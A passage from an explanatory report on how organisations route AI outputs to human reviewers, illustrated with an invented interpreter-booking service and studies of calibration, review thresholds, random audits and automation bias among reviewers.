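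*Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) likewise found that confident learning misses many errors to keep its flags accurate, particularly when wrong labels have already made the model worse. For the booking service, a receptionist's occasional wrong menu choice is easier to catch than a hospital recording all its Cantonese speakers as Mandarin speakers. The flags are useful as a list of clients to phone, but the estimate of how many labels are wrong is not safe to use.

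### What the checks leave behind

Suppose the booking service runs its checks on the week's 10,000 assignments and counts each stopped booking only under the first check it fails.

| Check | Bookings stopped | Of which wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rules | 24 | 20 |
| Agreement between fields | 56 | 18 |
| Range and outlier tests | 90 | 7 |
| Comparison with the client's last booking | 30 | 5 |
| All four | 200 | 50 |

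The table leaves out the tests on totals and the test calls because they point to a faulty process, not to a particular booking. The four checks catch half of the 100 errors and raise 150 false alarms. That leaves 9,800 unflagged bookings containing 50 errors, so a reviewer who reads them will encounter an average of one error per 196 bookings (0.51%), compared with one per 100 before the checks.

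The remaining errors are also harder to recognise, because the checks have already removed the bookings in which two fields contradict each other or a value looks strange, which a person would have noticed too. In the other 50, the language matches, the calendar is free and the journey is short, but some contain a mistake that the reviewer could find only by looking outside the booking screen.

*Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026) tested how well loan staff notice errors in documents that show no obvious sign of them. Reviewers made 132 judgements of financial documents that the researchers had altered with AI, and in only 14 (10.6%) did they raise a concern that matched an actual alteration. They judged the document clear in 115 cases, and in the other three they suspected something that was also in the genuine document. In two of the 14 successes, the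 reviewer could not link the account in a balance letter to the brokerage statement that came with it, a mismatch that software might have found. Accidental errors may be easier to spot than these deliberate forgeries, but some, such as an interpreter booked in the wrong language, leave just as little trace on the screen.

Adding automatic checks can lower reviewers' catch rate even when they work as well as before, and a manager who doesn't expect this may blame them. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the errors that the checks can find and 20% of the others, and there are 50 of each. Without the checks, they catch 45 of the first kind and 10 of the second, or 55% overall. With the checks, they see only the second kind, so their catch rate drops to 20%.

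On the same figures, the checks add little if the review stays as it was. Checks and reviewers together stop 60 errors a week, only five more than the reviewers would have stopped alone. The larger gain is that nobody has to compare languages and calendars by eye any more, so the service can use that time to look for the other 40 errors by opening the original requests and phoning clients.

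## Choosing which outputs a person checks and for how long

After its automatic checks, the invented booking service still has 9,800 bookings a week, 50 of them wrong. Spending two minutes on each booking would take 327 hours, enough work for eight full-time reviewers. The service can't afford that, so it needs *routing*, which means deciding which bookings a person sees and which go through unseen.

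An organization could choose which outputs a person checks based on the AI system's confidence, disagreement between models or repeated runs, the harm an error would do, or chance. Confidence is the obvious place to start because it is easy to obtain and seems to be what a manager needs.

### Calibration

A service can get a confidence score by prompting the model for one, by reading the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer, or by training a second, smaller model to predict which answers are wrong.

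A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the outputs are correct:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{score} = s) = s$$

Of 1,000 bookings with a score of 0.9, about 900 should be right. People can test this by sorting past outputs into groups with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with the share of its outputs that were correct. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the *expected calibration error*.

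A calibrated score can still be useless for routing. About 99.5% of the remaining bookings are right, so a system that gave every booking a score of 0.995 would be almost perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer would have no idea which ones to open. The *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), separates the two properties:

**Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty**

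The calibration error here uses squared gaps. Resolution measures how much the share of correct outputs varies between groups, and uncertainty depends only on the overall share. A lower Brier score is better. Routing depends on resolution, which is harder to fix than calibration. If outputs scored 0.6 are right 80% of the time, relabeling 0.6 as 0.8 corrects the calibration but leaves the outputs in the same order.

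Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found a case of good calibration with little resolution. They gave a small Google model 10,705 questions, nearly all with a passage that contained the answer, and it got 81% right. The model's stated confidence had an expected calibration error of only 0.07. But the model used just eight different confidence values, and a correct answer had a higher score than a wrong one only 57% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% by chance.

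Alves and Vermeersch also trained a classifier on the numbers inside the model as it finishes an answer. The classifier's scores were worse calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.22, but ranked the correct answer above the wrong one 88% of the time.

### Setting a threshold

The usual rule is to accept every output with a score at or above some threshold *t* and have a person review the rest. The number of wrong outputs that nobody sees is then

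**unseen errors = outputs × P(wrong and score ≥ t)**

Raising the threshold reduces the number of unseen errors but increases the number of reviews. The table, calculated from Alves and Vermeersch's results, shows the share of answers a person would have to check for the unchecked answers to reach a given accuracy.

| Accuracy of unchecked answers | Trained classifier | Word probabilities | Stated confidence | Trained classifier, unfamiliar questions |
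|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14.5% | 28.2% | 100% | 60.9% |
| 95% | 37.9% | 84.6% | 100% | 79.3% |
| 97% | 61.8% | 91.6% | 100% | 91.0% |

At the 95% target, 43% of the answers in the classifier's review queue were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers, so reviewers would find more than twice as many errors per answer checked as they would in a random sample. Raising the target to 97% would mean checking another 24 of every 100 answers to find about two more errors.

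The last column comes from six sets of questions that the classifier had not trained on, and the model got only 65% of these right. Its figures are a best case, because Alves and Vermeersch chose new thresholds using the same answers they measured. When they kept a threshold of 0.5 from the original questions, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 95% to 88%. They tested only one small model, so a booking service shouldn't rely on these percentages, but it should expect to choose a new threshold whenever its requests change.

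A service can set a confidence threshold with a modest number of labelled cases, if it allows for chance error in that sample. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used JEV, a commercial service that returns a verdict and its probability, to decide which of two answers was better. It sent low-confidence cases to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's much more expensive model, rather than to a person. With about 100 labelled cases, choosing a threshold that looked good enough on those cases left about a 45% risk that the combined system would be over two percentage points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone. Choosing the threshold by a cautious lower estimate of accuracy cut that risk to about 5%.

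The share of cases passed on ranged from 25% on one set of comparisons to 74% on another. A manager therefore can't tell how many reviewers a threshold requires until she tries it on her own cases.

### Confident errors

A threshold only helps catch errors with low confidence scores. In the tests by Li and colleagues, 25% to 41% of GPT-6's errors in comparing answers had confidence scores of 0.9 or more, as did 12% to 21% of JEV's. Someone who reviewed only answers scored below 0.9 would never see those errors. She could raise the threshold to catch them, but most answers with very high scores are correct, so she would soon be reviewing nearly everything.

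Other recent studies also find that many errors have high confidence scores. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Wired for Overconfidence* that language models tend to state too much confidence when they get facts wrong. In two models, they traced this overconfidence to a small set of internal components, and adjusting those components substantially improved calibration. This may eventually help developers, but a company that rents a model usually can't change its components.

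ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and computed Brier scores from the confidence they stated. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875. Five of the models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with 0.103, and a human volunteer scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than Google's previous generation, with nearly all its stated confidences either close to 25% or above 80%.

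The questions were a deliberate stress test, and some had answers that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. Companies have also released stronger models since. But the results are a good reason to test each new model's confidence rather than assume it has improved.

Trained scores do better but still miss errors. In a finance example in *Pinocchio* (2026), reviewing the half of the answers with the lowest scores would have caught 83% of the errors, but 27 of the 571 answers in the "reliable" group were wrong. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compares ways to choose which answers to financial questions to review when people can check only some of them. For models that tended to be confident in their wrong answers, a classifier that used the model's internal signals caught more errors than any score based on the output alone. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from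 Meta, the same kind of classifier caught only 26% of the confident errors.

Better calibration wouldn't help when the receptionist has entered the wrong language. The AI system can be right to be 99% sure that Ms Chen is a suitable Mandarin interpreter, even though Mandarin isn't the language needed.

### Eight set-ups under one review rule

The meaning of a threshold can also change when someone alters the model's instructions. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) tested this with 1,200 questions that British MPs asked the prime minister between 1997 and 2008. Human coders had already assigned each question to one of 21 policy topics. Yorke had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, assign topics in eight set-ups that a public body might reasonably choose.

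The standard set-up gave the model topic descriptions, a coding rule and six worked examples, and asked for a label. Each of the other seven changed one thing, such as leaving out the examples, naming the historical period or asking for step-by-step reasoning before the label. All eight were about equally accurate, matching the human coders on 68.2% to 70.3% of the questions.

Yorke then applied the same hypothetical rule to all of them, which was to flag any label with a score below 0.99 for human review. The score was the highest probability the model gave to any valid topic code at one point in its output.

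| | Standard | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Labels flagged for review | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy of all labels | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Accuracy of unflagged labels | 83.6% | 68.7% |

Across the eight set-ups, the share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. By these figures, reviewers would have seen about 65% of the wrong labels in the standard set-up and less than 2% with step-by-step reasoning. In both cases, an agency could truthfully say that a person reviews every uncertain output.

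The difference may come partly from how Yorke extracted the scores. When the model reasons before it answers, the software may read the probability at a point before the final label, so the score may not measure the model's confidence in that label. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. But a badly extracted score harms a review as much as a badly calibrated one, and the first sign of either may be that unexpectedly few outputs are queued for a person to check.

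The study covers one task and one model, and usable data survive for only eight of the 17 set-ups that Yorke ran. The human labels are also open to dispute. For example, the coders filed an MP's question about a women's refuge in financial crisis under law and crime, while three of the set-ups filed it under social welfare. No reviewers took part, so the 65% is the share of errors they would have had a chance to catch.

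### Disagreement between models or runs

A service can process each request several times and send a person the ones with conflicting results, instead of relying on a score. Yorke's eight set-ups gave conflicting labels to 291 of the 1,199 questions that all eight labelled. A reviewer who checked only those 291 would have seen just under half of the standard set-up's wrong labels. On another 191 questions, all eight gave the same label, but it differed from the human coders' label.

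Per question reviewed, disagreement between runs found about as many errors as confidence did in the standard set-up, but it took eight runs instead of one. Disagreement picked out about 24% of the questions, which contained 48% of the errors, while confidence picked out 36%, which contained 65%. Repeating an identical run is a much weaker test. When Yorke ran the standard set-up five times without changes, only 65 of the 1,200 questions ever changed label, so the repeats could have exposed fewer than a fifth of the errors.

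Using models from different companies seems better, since they are less likely to make the same mistakes. Huang, Pei and Wang (2026) tried this in *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges*, with one model from Meta and one from Google. The models had to match 2,000 garbled payment descriptions to merchants in a list, or report that no merchant matched. The researchers accepted a label if both models gave it and the confidence thresholds were met, and set the other cases aside for review.

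The two models agreed on 1,633 cases, and 51 of those labels were wrong, so a reviewer who looked only at disagreements would have missed all 51 errors. In 46 of the 51, both models had reported no match although experts had found one. Lowering the confidence threshold to zero corrected none of the 46. Two other models corrected some, but all four models got 24 of them wrong.

When models read the same evidence, the same gap in it can mislead them. Li and colleagues cite a similar result, in which three other low-priced models repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors.

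Huang and colleagues conclude that someone must also check a sample of the accepted labels, especially the "no match" labels. Of the accepted "no match" labels, 6.6% were wrong, compared with 0.5% of the accepted matches. The booking service could likewise compare error rates for different kinds of booking and check more of the kind with the highest rate.

### Stakes

A service can also send a booking to a person because an error would be serious, however unlikely the error seems. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a rule for this by comparing two expected costs. Accepting an output costs the probability that it is wrong times the harm of an error. Reviewing it costs the reviewer's time, plus the probability that it is still wrong afterwards times the same harm. Review is cheaper if

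**probability correct < 1 − error rate after review − (cost of review ÷ cost of an error)**

Suppose that a review takes two minutes and leaves 0.2% of the bookings wrong, and that the service measures harm in minutes of lost work.

| Booking | Cost of an error | Review if probability correct is below |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute call to confirm a date | 10 minutes | 79.8% |
| Ordinary appointment | 200 minutes | 98.8% |
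| Client with a warning about a violent ex-husband | 10,000 minutes | 99.8% |

If a booking is 99.5% likely to be correct, a person would check it if the file contained the warning, but not if it were an ordinary appointment. A single threshold for all bookings would be either too strict for ordinary appointments or too lax for files with the warning.

Lonkar's argument is purely theoretical, and the rule requires a calibrated probability, which few services have. A service can skip the calculation for its most serious cases and have a person check all of them, for example every booking with a note, every court hearing and every operation. This also catches errors in outputs with high confidence scores, because the choice doesn't depend on the model's score. But it doesn't show where the errors are, so a mistake in an ordinary appointment still goes through.

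Lonkar also limits the number of outputs sent for review to what the available staff can handle. If no threshold satisfies both that limit and the limit on errors, the system isn't ready to run without a full review. The manager shouldn't relax the threshold after seeing the test results, even if the staff are already in place and the queue is too long.

### How long to check

Suppose the booking service combines these grounds. A person checks every booking with a note, every booking for a court hearing or operation, and every booking where two models read the request differently. The person also checks the bookings with the lowest confidence scores, up to a total of 800. Those 800 contain 30 of the 50 errors, an error rate of 3.75%, while the other 9,000 contain 20, a rate of 0.22%.

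The reviewers could skim the 800 or study them at length. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a preprint by an independent researcher, offers a way to choose. It treats checking as a search and borrows its main formula from Koopman, who studied search for the US Navy in the 1940s. If a searcher looks steadily and has no idea where the target is, the chance of not having found it yet falls exponentially. For an output that contains an error, the catch rate after *V* minutes of checking is

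$$s(V) = 1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$$

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If κ is one minute, a reviewer finds 63% of the errors in the first minute, 63% of the remainder in the second, and so on, for a total of 86% after two minutes and 95% after three.

Next come the costs. An error that the reviewer finds takes *R* minutes to repair, and one that escapes costs *c* minutes later on, often of somebody else's time. If *q* is the error rate, the expected cost of checking one output for *V* minutes is

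$$V + q\,[\,s(V)\,R + (1 - s(V))\,c\,]$$

More checking is worthwhile as long as another minute saves more than a minute. At the start, checking finds errors at a rate of *q*/κ per minute, and each find saves *c* − *R*. Checking therefore pays only if the error rate is above the break-even rate

$$q^{*} = \frac{\kappa}{c - R}$$

As the reviewer goes on, the chance that an undiscovered error remains shrinks, and so does the value of the next minute. It falls to exactly one minute saved per minute spent after

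$$V^{*} = \kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^{*}}$$

For the booking service, let κ be 1 minute, *R* 10 minutes and *c* 200 minutes. The break-even rate is then 1/190, or 0.53%. The flagged bookings, at 3.75%, are well above it, and the best time to spend checking each one is ln(3.75/0.53), or about 2 minutes. Reviewers would then catch about 26 of the 30 errors (86%) in 27 hours of work a week.

The error rate in the other 9,000 bookings is below break-even. Spending a minute on each would take 150 hours and catch about 13 errors, which would save only 40 hours. The review is worthwhile only because the bookings are sorted first. Without sorting, the error rate across all 9,800 would be 0.51%, also just below break-even, and applying the formula would mean checking none of them.

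In the model, the share of outputs with an undiscovered error after the best checking time equals the break-even rate, whatever the initial error rate. For the flagged bookings, that means about four escaped errors a week. If a better AI system halved the errors on the list to 15, the best checking time would fall to 1.3 minutes, but about four errors would still escape. The service would save time without making fewer mistakes, at least until the AI became good enough that checking was no longer worthwhile.

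Making errors easier to find reduces the number that go undetected. If κ fell to half a minute, perhaps because the original request appeared beside the booking, the best checking time would be 1.3 minutes and only about two errors would go undetected.

### The cost of trusting the system too much

All of this assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate. Suppose she believes it is *m* times lower than it is. If she still checks at all, Lijo shows that she spends κ ln *m* fewer minutes on each output and lets through *m* times as many errors. The total loss per output, including the cost of the extra errors, is

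$$\kappa\,(m - 1 - \ln m)$$

Suppose the booking service's reviewers think that 1.75% of the flagged bookings are wrong, when the true figure is 3.75%. They will spend 1.2 minutes on each booking and catch 70% of the errors, so they will miss nine a week instead of four. Their timesheets will show ten fewer hours of checking, but the extra failed appointments will waste 16 hours of the service's and its clients' time. After allowing for the time saved on repairs, the net loss is about five hours a week.

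Trusting the system too little does less harm than trusting it too much. Overestimating the error rate tenfold loses 1.4κ per output, whereas underestimating it tenfold loses up to 6.7κ. In the booking service, reviewers who underestimated it tenfold would believe the rate was below break-even and check nothing, for a net loss of 55 hours a week. A manager who isn't sure of the error rate should therefore assume a high one.

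### Where the assumptions fail

The exponential formula is the most doubtful part for silent errors because it implies that enough time will reveal any error. More time at the screen won't reveal that a request names the wrong language. If 10 of the 30 flagged errors are of this kind, two minutes at the screen will catch 17 errors, or 57%, and another five minutes will add at most three.

Lijo tried other formulas, in which errors become easier or harder to find as the search goes on. With these, the best checking time no longer depended on the logarithm of the error rate. But in 11 of 12 comparisons, trusting the system too much shortened checking and let more errors escape. In the remaining comparison, it neither lengthened checking nor reduced the number of escaped errors. This pattern is more credible than the exact number of minutes.

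The model also leaves out false alarms, allows only one error per output and assumes that every repair is correct. More importantly, it assumes that reviewers minimise the total time lost, including other people's. A reviewer whose manager counts bookings per hour has little reason to think about a patient who can't follow her surgeon. If the reviewer acted as though a missed error wasted 100 minutes, her best checking time would be 1.2 minutes, the same as for the reviewers who trusted the system too much, so her manager couldn't tell from the timesheets which problem she had.

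None of the model's constants is easy to measure. Lijo's only experiment used an AI reviewer, so nobody has yet shown that people check as the model predicts. The model is still useful for rough comparisons, such as whether to read 9,000 bookings for a minute each or 800 for two minutes each, but managers shouldn't use it to decide exactly how long a reviewer spends on each one.

### Why 200 random checks are still needed

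By the same arithmetic, the service should never check the other 9,000 bookings. Suppose it checks a random 200 of them each week, spending five minutes on each to compare it with the original request or confirm it with the client. That takes 17 hours and finds an average of 0.44 errors, less than one every two weeks, so it isn't worth the time as a way of catching errors.

Without the checks, the service could not know that the 9,000 bookings contain only 20 errors. Reviewers see bookings selected by confidence, disagreement and stakes, so their corrections provide no information about the rest. The unseen bookings could come to contain more errors without any change in the list of 800.

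Suppose a hospital group redesigns its request form, and the AI system no longer receives the box for requesting a female interpreter. Each week, 180 women who asked for a female interpreter get a man. The system gives these bookings high confidence scores because nothing in the requests looks unusual, and a second model given the same requests produces the same results. With no note attached, all 180 bookings go through without a person checking them. Some of the women may put up with it and say nothing.

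The unseen bookings now contain 200 errors instead of 20, or 2.2%. A random sample of 200 bookings will include four or five errors on average and has a 99% chance of including at least one, compared with 67% for a sample of 50. Since finding one error in a week is common even when nothing has changed, the service might investigate whenever it finds three or more. That would happen in about one week in a hundred if nothing had changed, and in 82% of weeks after the form changed. A smaller increase, say from 20 errors to 40, could still go unnoticed for months.

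The random checks are also the only fair test of the routing. The service needs to know how many high-scoring bookings are wrong to tell whether bookings scored 0.95 are right 95% of the time and whether the threshold is in the right place. Alves and Vermeersch recommend that people review some high-confidence answers for this reason, and so that the classifier can learn from them.

Random checks are needed even to justify leaving the 9,000 unchecked, because, as Lijo points out, that decision depends on an error rate that someone has to establish by checking. To be 95% confident that the rate is below the break-even *q*\*, a service needs about 3/*q*\* checks in a row without an error. For the booking service that is about 570, or three weeks of random checks. Even at the true rate of 0.22%, 570 outputs would contain at least one error about seven times in ten, so the service would probably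 need more than three weeks.

Software should draw the 200, since a reviewer who picks them herself will tend to choose bookings that look odd.

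## What reviewers catch and miss in experiments

The plan for the booking service assumed a reviewer who spends two minutes on each flagged booking would catch 86% of the errors. That figure came from a formula, and ordinary work can't show whether it is realistic because nobody counts the errors reviewers miss. Researchers therefore plant a known number of errors among the outputs.

### Catch rates for different kinds of error

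In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues paid 2,784 people in the United States to check figures from companies' greenhouse gas reports. Participants saw a table and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and judged whether the figure was correct. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, for example from business travel.) The researchers had written the statements, imitating mistakes that language models make with such tables. Experts had already established the right answers.

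Everyone saw the same ten tables. The first three figures were all correct for some people and all wrong for others, and four of the remaining seven were wrong for everyone.

| Planted error | Share of people who caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| A number from the wrong year or category | 77% |
| A number that the definitions rule out | 31% |

Reviewers could catch wrong digits by checking whether the number appeared in the table, which software could probably do too. A number from the wrong year did appear in the table, so reviewers also had to read the headings. To catch the last kind of error, they had to apply rules, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company. More than two thirds of reviewers accepted the wrong number in that case, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

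The booking service's misreading of "Chinese" is an error of this last kind. If the 30 errors among its flagged bookings were split evenly among the three kinds, reviewers with these catch rates would catch 19 and miss 11, including seven misread rules.

Confusion about the rules, rather than trust in the AI, may explain the 31%. In one other table, the suggested figure was right, but only someone who knew two ways of counting emissions from electricity could tell. Just 21% of people accepted it. Anyone who simply trusted the AI would have accepted it, so many people probably didn't understand the rules. Beck and colleagues had no group that did the task without suggestions, so they can't say how many of the errors people would have made anyway.

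People spent about as long on the wrong figures (54 seconds on average) as on the right ones (55 seconds), so the errors apparently didn't slow them down.

Programmers did no better with code they could run and test. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each wrote six short Python functions with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent error, meaning that it passed the automatic checks on the screen but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only the basics. Participants fixed the error in 28 of 71 attempts at these tasks (39%).

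Programmers fixed 8% of the silent errors on the hardest task and 75% on the easiest. The rate also rose with skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, though only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This is a reason for a booking service to prefer a reviewer who knows about languages to one who knows about AI.

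Many participants who missed an error had done some checking. Some ran general tests that couldn't have revealed it, and some saw evidence of the error and misread it.

These participants were also usually confident when they missed an error, rating their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 misses. A manager therefore can't find the bad reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are. Asking how thoroughly they checked may work slightly better. Sixteen people fixed one silent error and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. But comparing ratings between people wasn't very informative, because people use the scale differently.

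Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they found the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairs, so the difference doesn't mean that another five minutes would have revealed the missed errors.

### Evidence for automation bias

A missed error does not by itself show automation bias (following the machine instead of the evidence), because the error may have been hard to find. To show the bias, an experiment has to vary the machine's role and keep everything else the same.

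In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10. They changed only the label on the mark. About half the teachers read that a colleague had given it, and the others read that an algorithm had.

The mark provided was always wrong. In the harsh version, a checklist showed four of the five answers were correct, so a fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so a fair mark was 2. Each teacher saw one exercise and entered a mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair mark.

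| | Distance, "colleague" | Distance, "algorithm" | Adjusted difference (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh: 5 instead of 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient: 5 instead of 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected a harsh mark less fully if they thought it came from an algorithm. After adjusting for factors such as the teacher's subject, age and county, the difference is 22% of the distance under the "colleague" label. The unadjusted difference between the two averages is 0.20, or 14%.

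The label made no significant difference for lenient marks. That result is weak by itself, because the range includes an effect of 0.30, the same as for harsh marks. But when Goulas and colleagues analysed both versions together, the label's effect differed significantly between them.

Teachers deferred to the algorithm only when it was strict. Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh mark looks like a sign of competence, and they attribute most of the effect to the algorithm's perceived ability. But they also report that teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so some may have been justifying what they had already done. Goulas and colleagues call the analysis suggestive.

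The label also explains only a small part of the teachers' errors. Teachers who believed a colleague had suggested the mark, and who had a checklist, still gave marks that were 1.4 to 1.9 points from the fair mark on average. Some of that gap may come from the suggested 5 and some from reluctance to fail a student with a 2. The experiment can't separate these effects because no group marked the same exercise without a suggestion. If a booking service relabelled its AI's suggestions as a colleague's, its reviewers would probably still miss most of the errors they miss now.

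### Labels that seem to prove themselves

A reviewer who can't see that one output is wrong might still notice a problem from the results over time. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would. In the first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An "AI" had labeled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

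The labels did not affect recovery. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

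| | Labelled high sensitivity | Labelled low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| **Drug that works equally for both** | | |
| Patients given the drug | 89% | 56% |
| Effectiveness rating (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
| **Useless drug** | | |
| Patients given the drug | 78% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians followed the labels and still believed them at the end. In the first experiment, this mistake is easier to understand after working out how many patients recovered in each group. At the average treatment rates, the expected shares are

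$$0.893 \times 70\% + 0.107 \times 20\% \approx 65\% \quad \text{(high)}$$

$$0.557 \times 70\% + 0.443 \times 20\% \approx 48\% \quad \text{(low)}$$

More of the "highly sensitive" patients recovered because the physicians had given more of them the drug. Anyone who compared the two groups' overall recovery rates would have concluded that the AI was right. To find the mistake, a physician had to compare the groups' treated patients with each other, and then their untreated patients. On average, each physician had left only three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few for a useful comparison.

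The booking service could make the same mistake if its AI labelled some interpreters "reliable" and reviewers gave those interpreters the easiest appointments. Those appointments would go well even if the labels were random.

The physicians' mistake in the second experiment is harder to excuse, because the same share of patients recovered in both groups, with or without treatment. In the "low sensitivity" group, the physicians treated about 11 patients and left 19 untreated, which was enough to see that the drug made little difference, but they still rated it 47 out of 100.

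The physicians arguably had good reason to trust the labels. Nobody had told them whether the AI had passed any tests, they knew nothing else about the patients, and doctors usually work with validated classifications. Vinas and colleagues accept that warning the physicians that the AI was experimental might have changed the results. They had also found the same pattern in an earlier study of internet users that didn't attribute the labels to an AI. The result may therefore apply to any label people receive before they see the evidence. Every physician saw labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have judged the drug without them.

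Dissanayake and colleagues gave the programmers in their experiment more direct feedback, showing them after three tasks how their solutions had performed. The share of silent errors that the programmers fixed rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. Everyone got the feedback, so practice may explain some of the rise. But learning that a particular piece of work was wrong is easier than working out from 60 recoveries that a classification is wrong. A booking service can give reviewers this more direct feedback by telling them which of the appointments they approved failed.

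### Attitudes, bonuses and extra typing

A manager might want to choose reviewers who are less inclined to trust a machine. Beck and colleagues asked 1,230 of their participants about their attitudes to AI a week before the task. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more of the wrong figures than those who liked it and were more accurate overall, though they also raised more false alarms.

Part of the sceptics' advantage may come from the design of the test. Four of the seven figures that counted were wrong, so someone who rejected all seven without reading them would have scored 57%, not far below the actual average of about 67%. On such a test, a person can raise her score by rejecting figures a little more readily, right and wrong alike. If only 1% of bookings were wrong, the same habit would produce 99 false alarms for every extra error caught.

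The other experiments are inconclusive on this question. Vinas and colleagues expected physicians who liked AI, or who thought this AI was reliable, to follow its labels more closely, but found no significant relationship. Goulas and colleagues found the effect of the "algorithm" label on harsh marks mainly among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but the differences between groups were uncertain. This evidence is too weak to justify hiring reviewers because they dislike AI. Still, the finding about confident teachers is a reason not to assume that the colleague who is best with computers will also be best at catching AI errors.

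A bonus for accuracy made no difference in Beck and colleagues' experiment. They offered half of the participants £0.75 for finishing among the most accurate 10%, on top of £1.95 for the task. For someone with an average chance of winning, the bonus was worth 7.5 pence. The result is weak evidence about whether a service should pay its reviewers more or give them more time.

People who saw three wrong figures at the start did about as well on the next seven as people who saw three correct ones. But three correct figures is a very short run, since a reviewer in a real job may see hundreds before finding an error.

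The experiment also tested the effect of extra work. Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to click "incorrect". Those who had to type rejected fewer figures. They accepted more of the wrong ones, but they also raised fewer false alarms. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) present the effect as a harm in the abstract of the version published in *Harvard Data Science Review*, because more wrong figures were accepted. According to the earlier preprint, 68% of the typing group's answers were correct, compared with 66% for the group that only clicked, and the two groups were equally accurate once the researchers allowed for differences such as age and time spent.

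The share of correct answers combines two rates that a manager needs to keep apart:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{4 \times \text{catch rate} + 3 \times (1 - \text{false alarm rate})}{7}$$

If typing lowered the catch rate by, for example, three percentage points, the false alarm rate must have fallen by at least four points for accuracy not to drop. Among the booking service's 800 flagged bookings, of which 30 are wrong, those changes would mean about one more missed error and 31 fewer false alarms a week. With the earlier figures of 200 minutes for a failed appointment and 10 minutes for a repair, the service would save time only if each false alarm wasted more than about five and a half minutes.

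False alarms may have dropped because reviewers who had to type the correct figure sometimes looked for it and found that the AI's figure was right. If so, a service that removed the typing to make rejection easier would also lose that second check.

### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found the opposite of automation bias. They hired 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists saw only the X-ray for some cases, and for others they also saw an AI's estimated probabilities of various diseases, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was an image classifier published in 2019 and trained on about 250,000 X-rays.

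The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see these predictions, they moved their own estimates towards them but did no better on average. Seeing the predictions improved diagnoses when the AI's predictions were very confident and made them worse when the predictions were uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure but harmed the performance of those who were already confident. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, improved the radiologists' diagnoses.

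Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine two pieces of evidence. In simplified form, a radiologist starts with her own odds that a patient has a disease and multiplies them by the strength of the AI's evidence:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{own odds} \times L^{w}$$

Here *L* is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is if the patient has the disease than if not, and *w* is the weight she gives the prediction. The correct weight is 1. A higher weight is automation bias, and a lower one is what Agarwal and colleagues call *automation neglect*.

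Suppose the radiologist thinks the odds are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and *L* is 8. With the correct weight, the new odds are 2 to 1, or 67%. With a weight of 0.5 she would get 41%, and with a weight of 1.5 she would get 85%.

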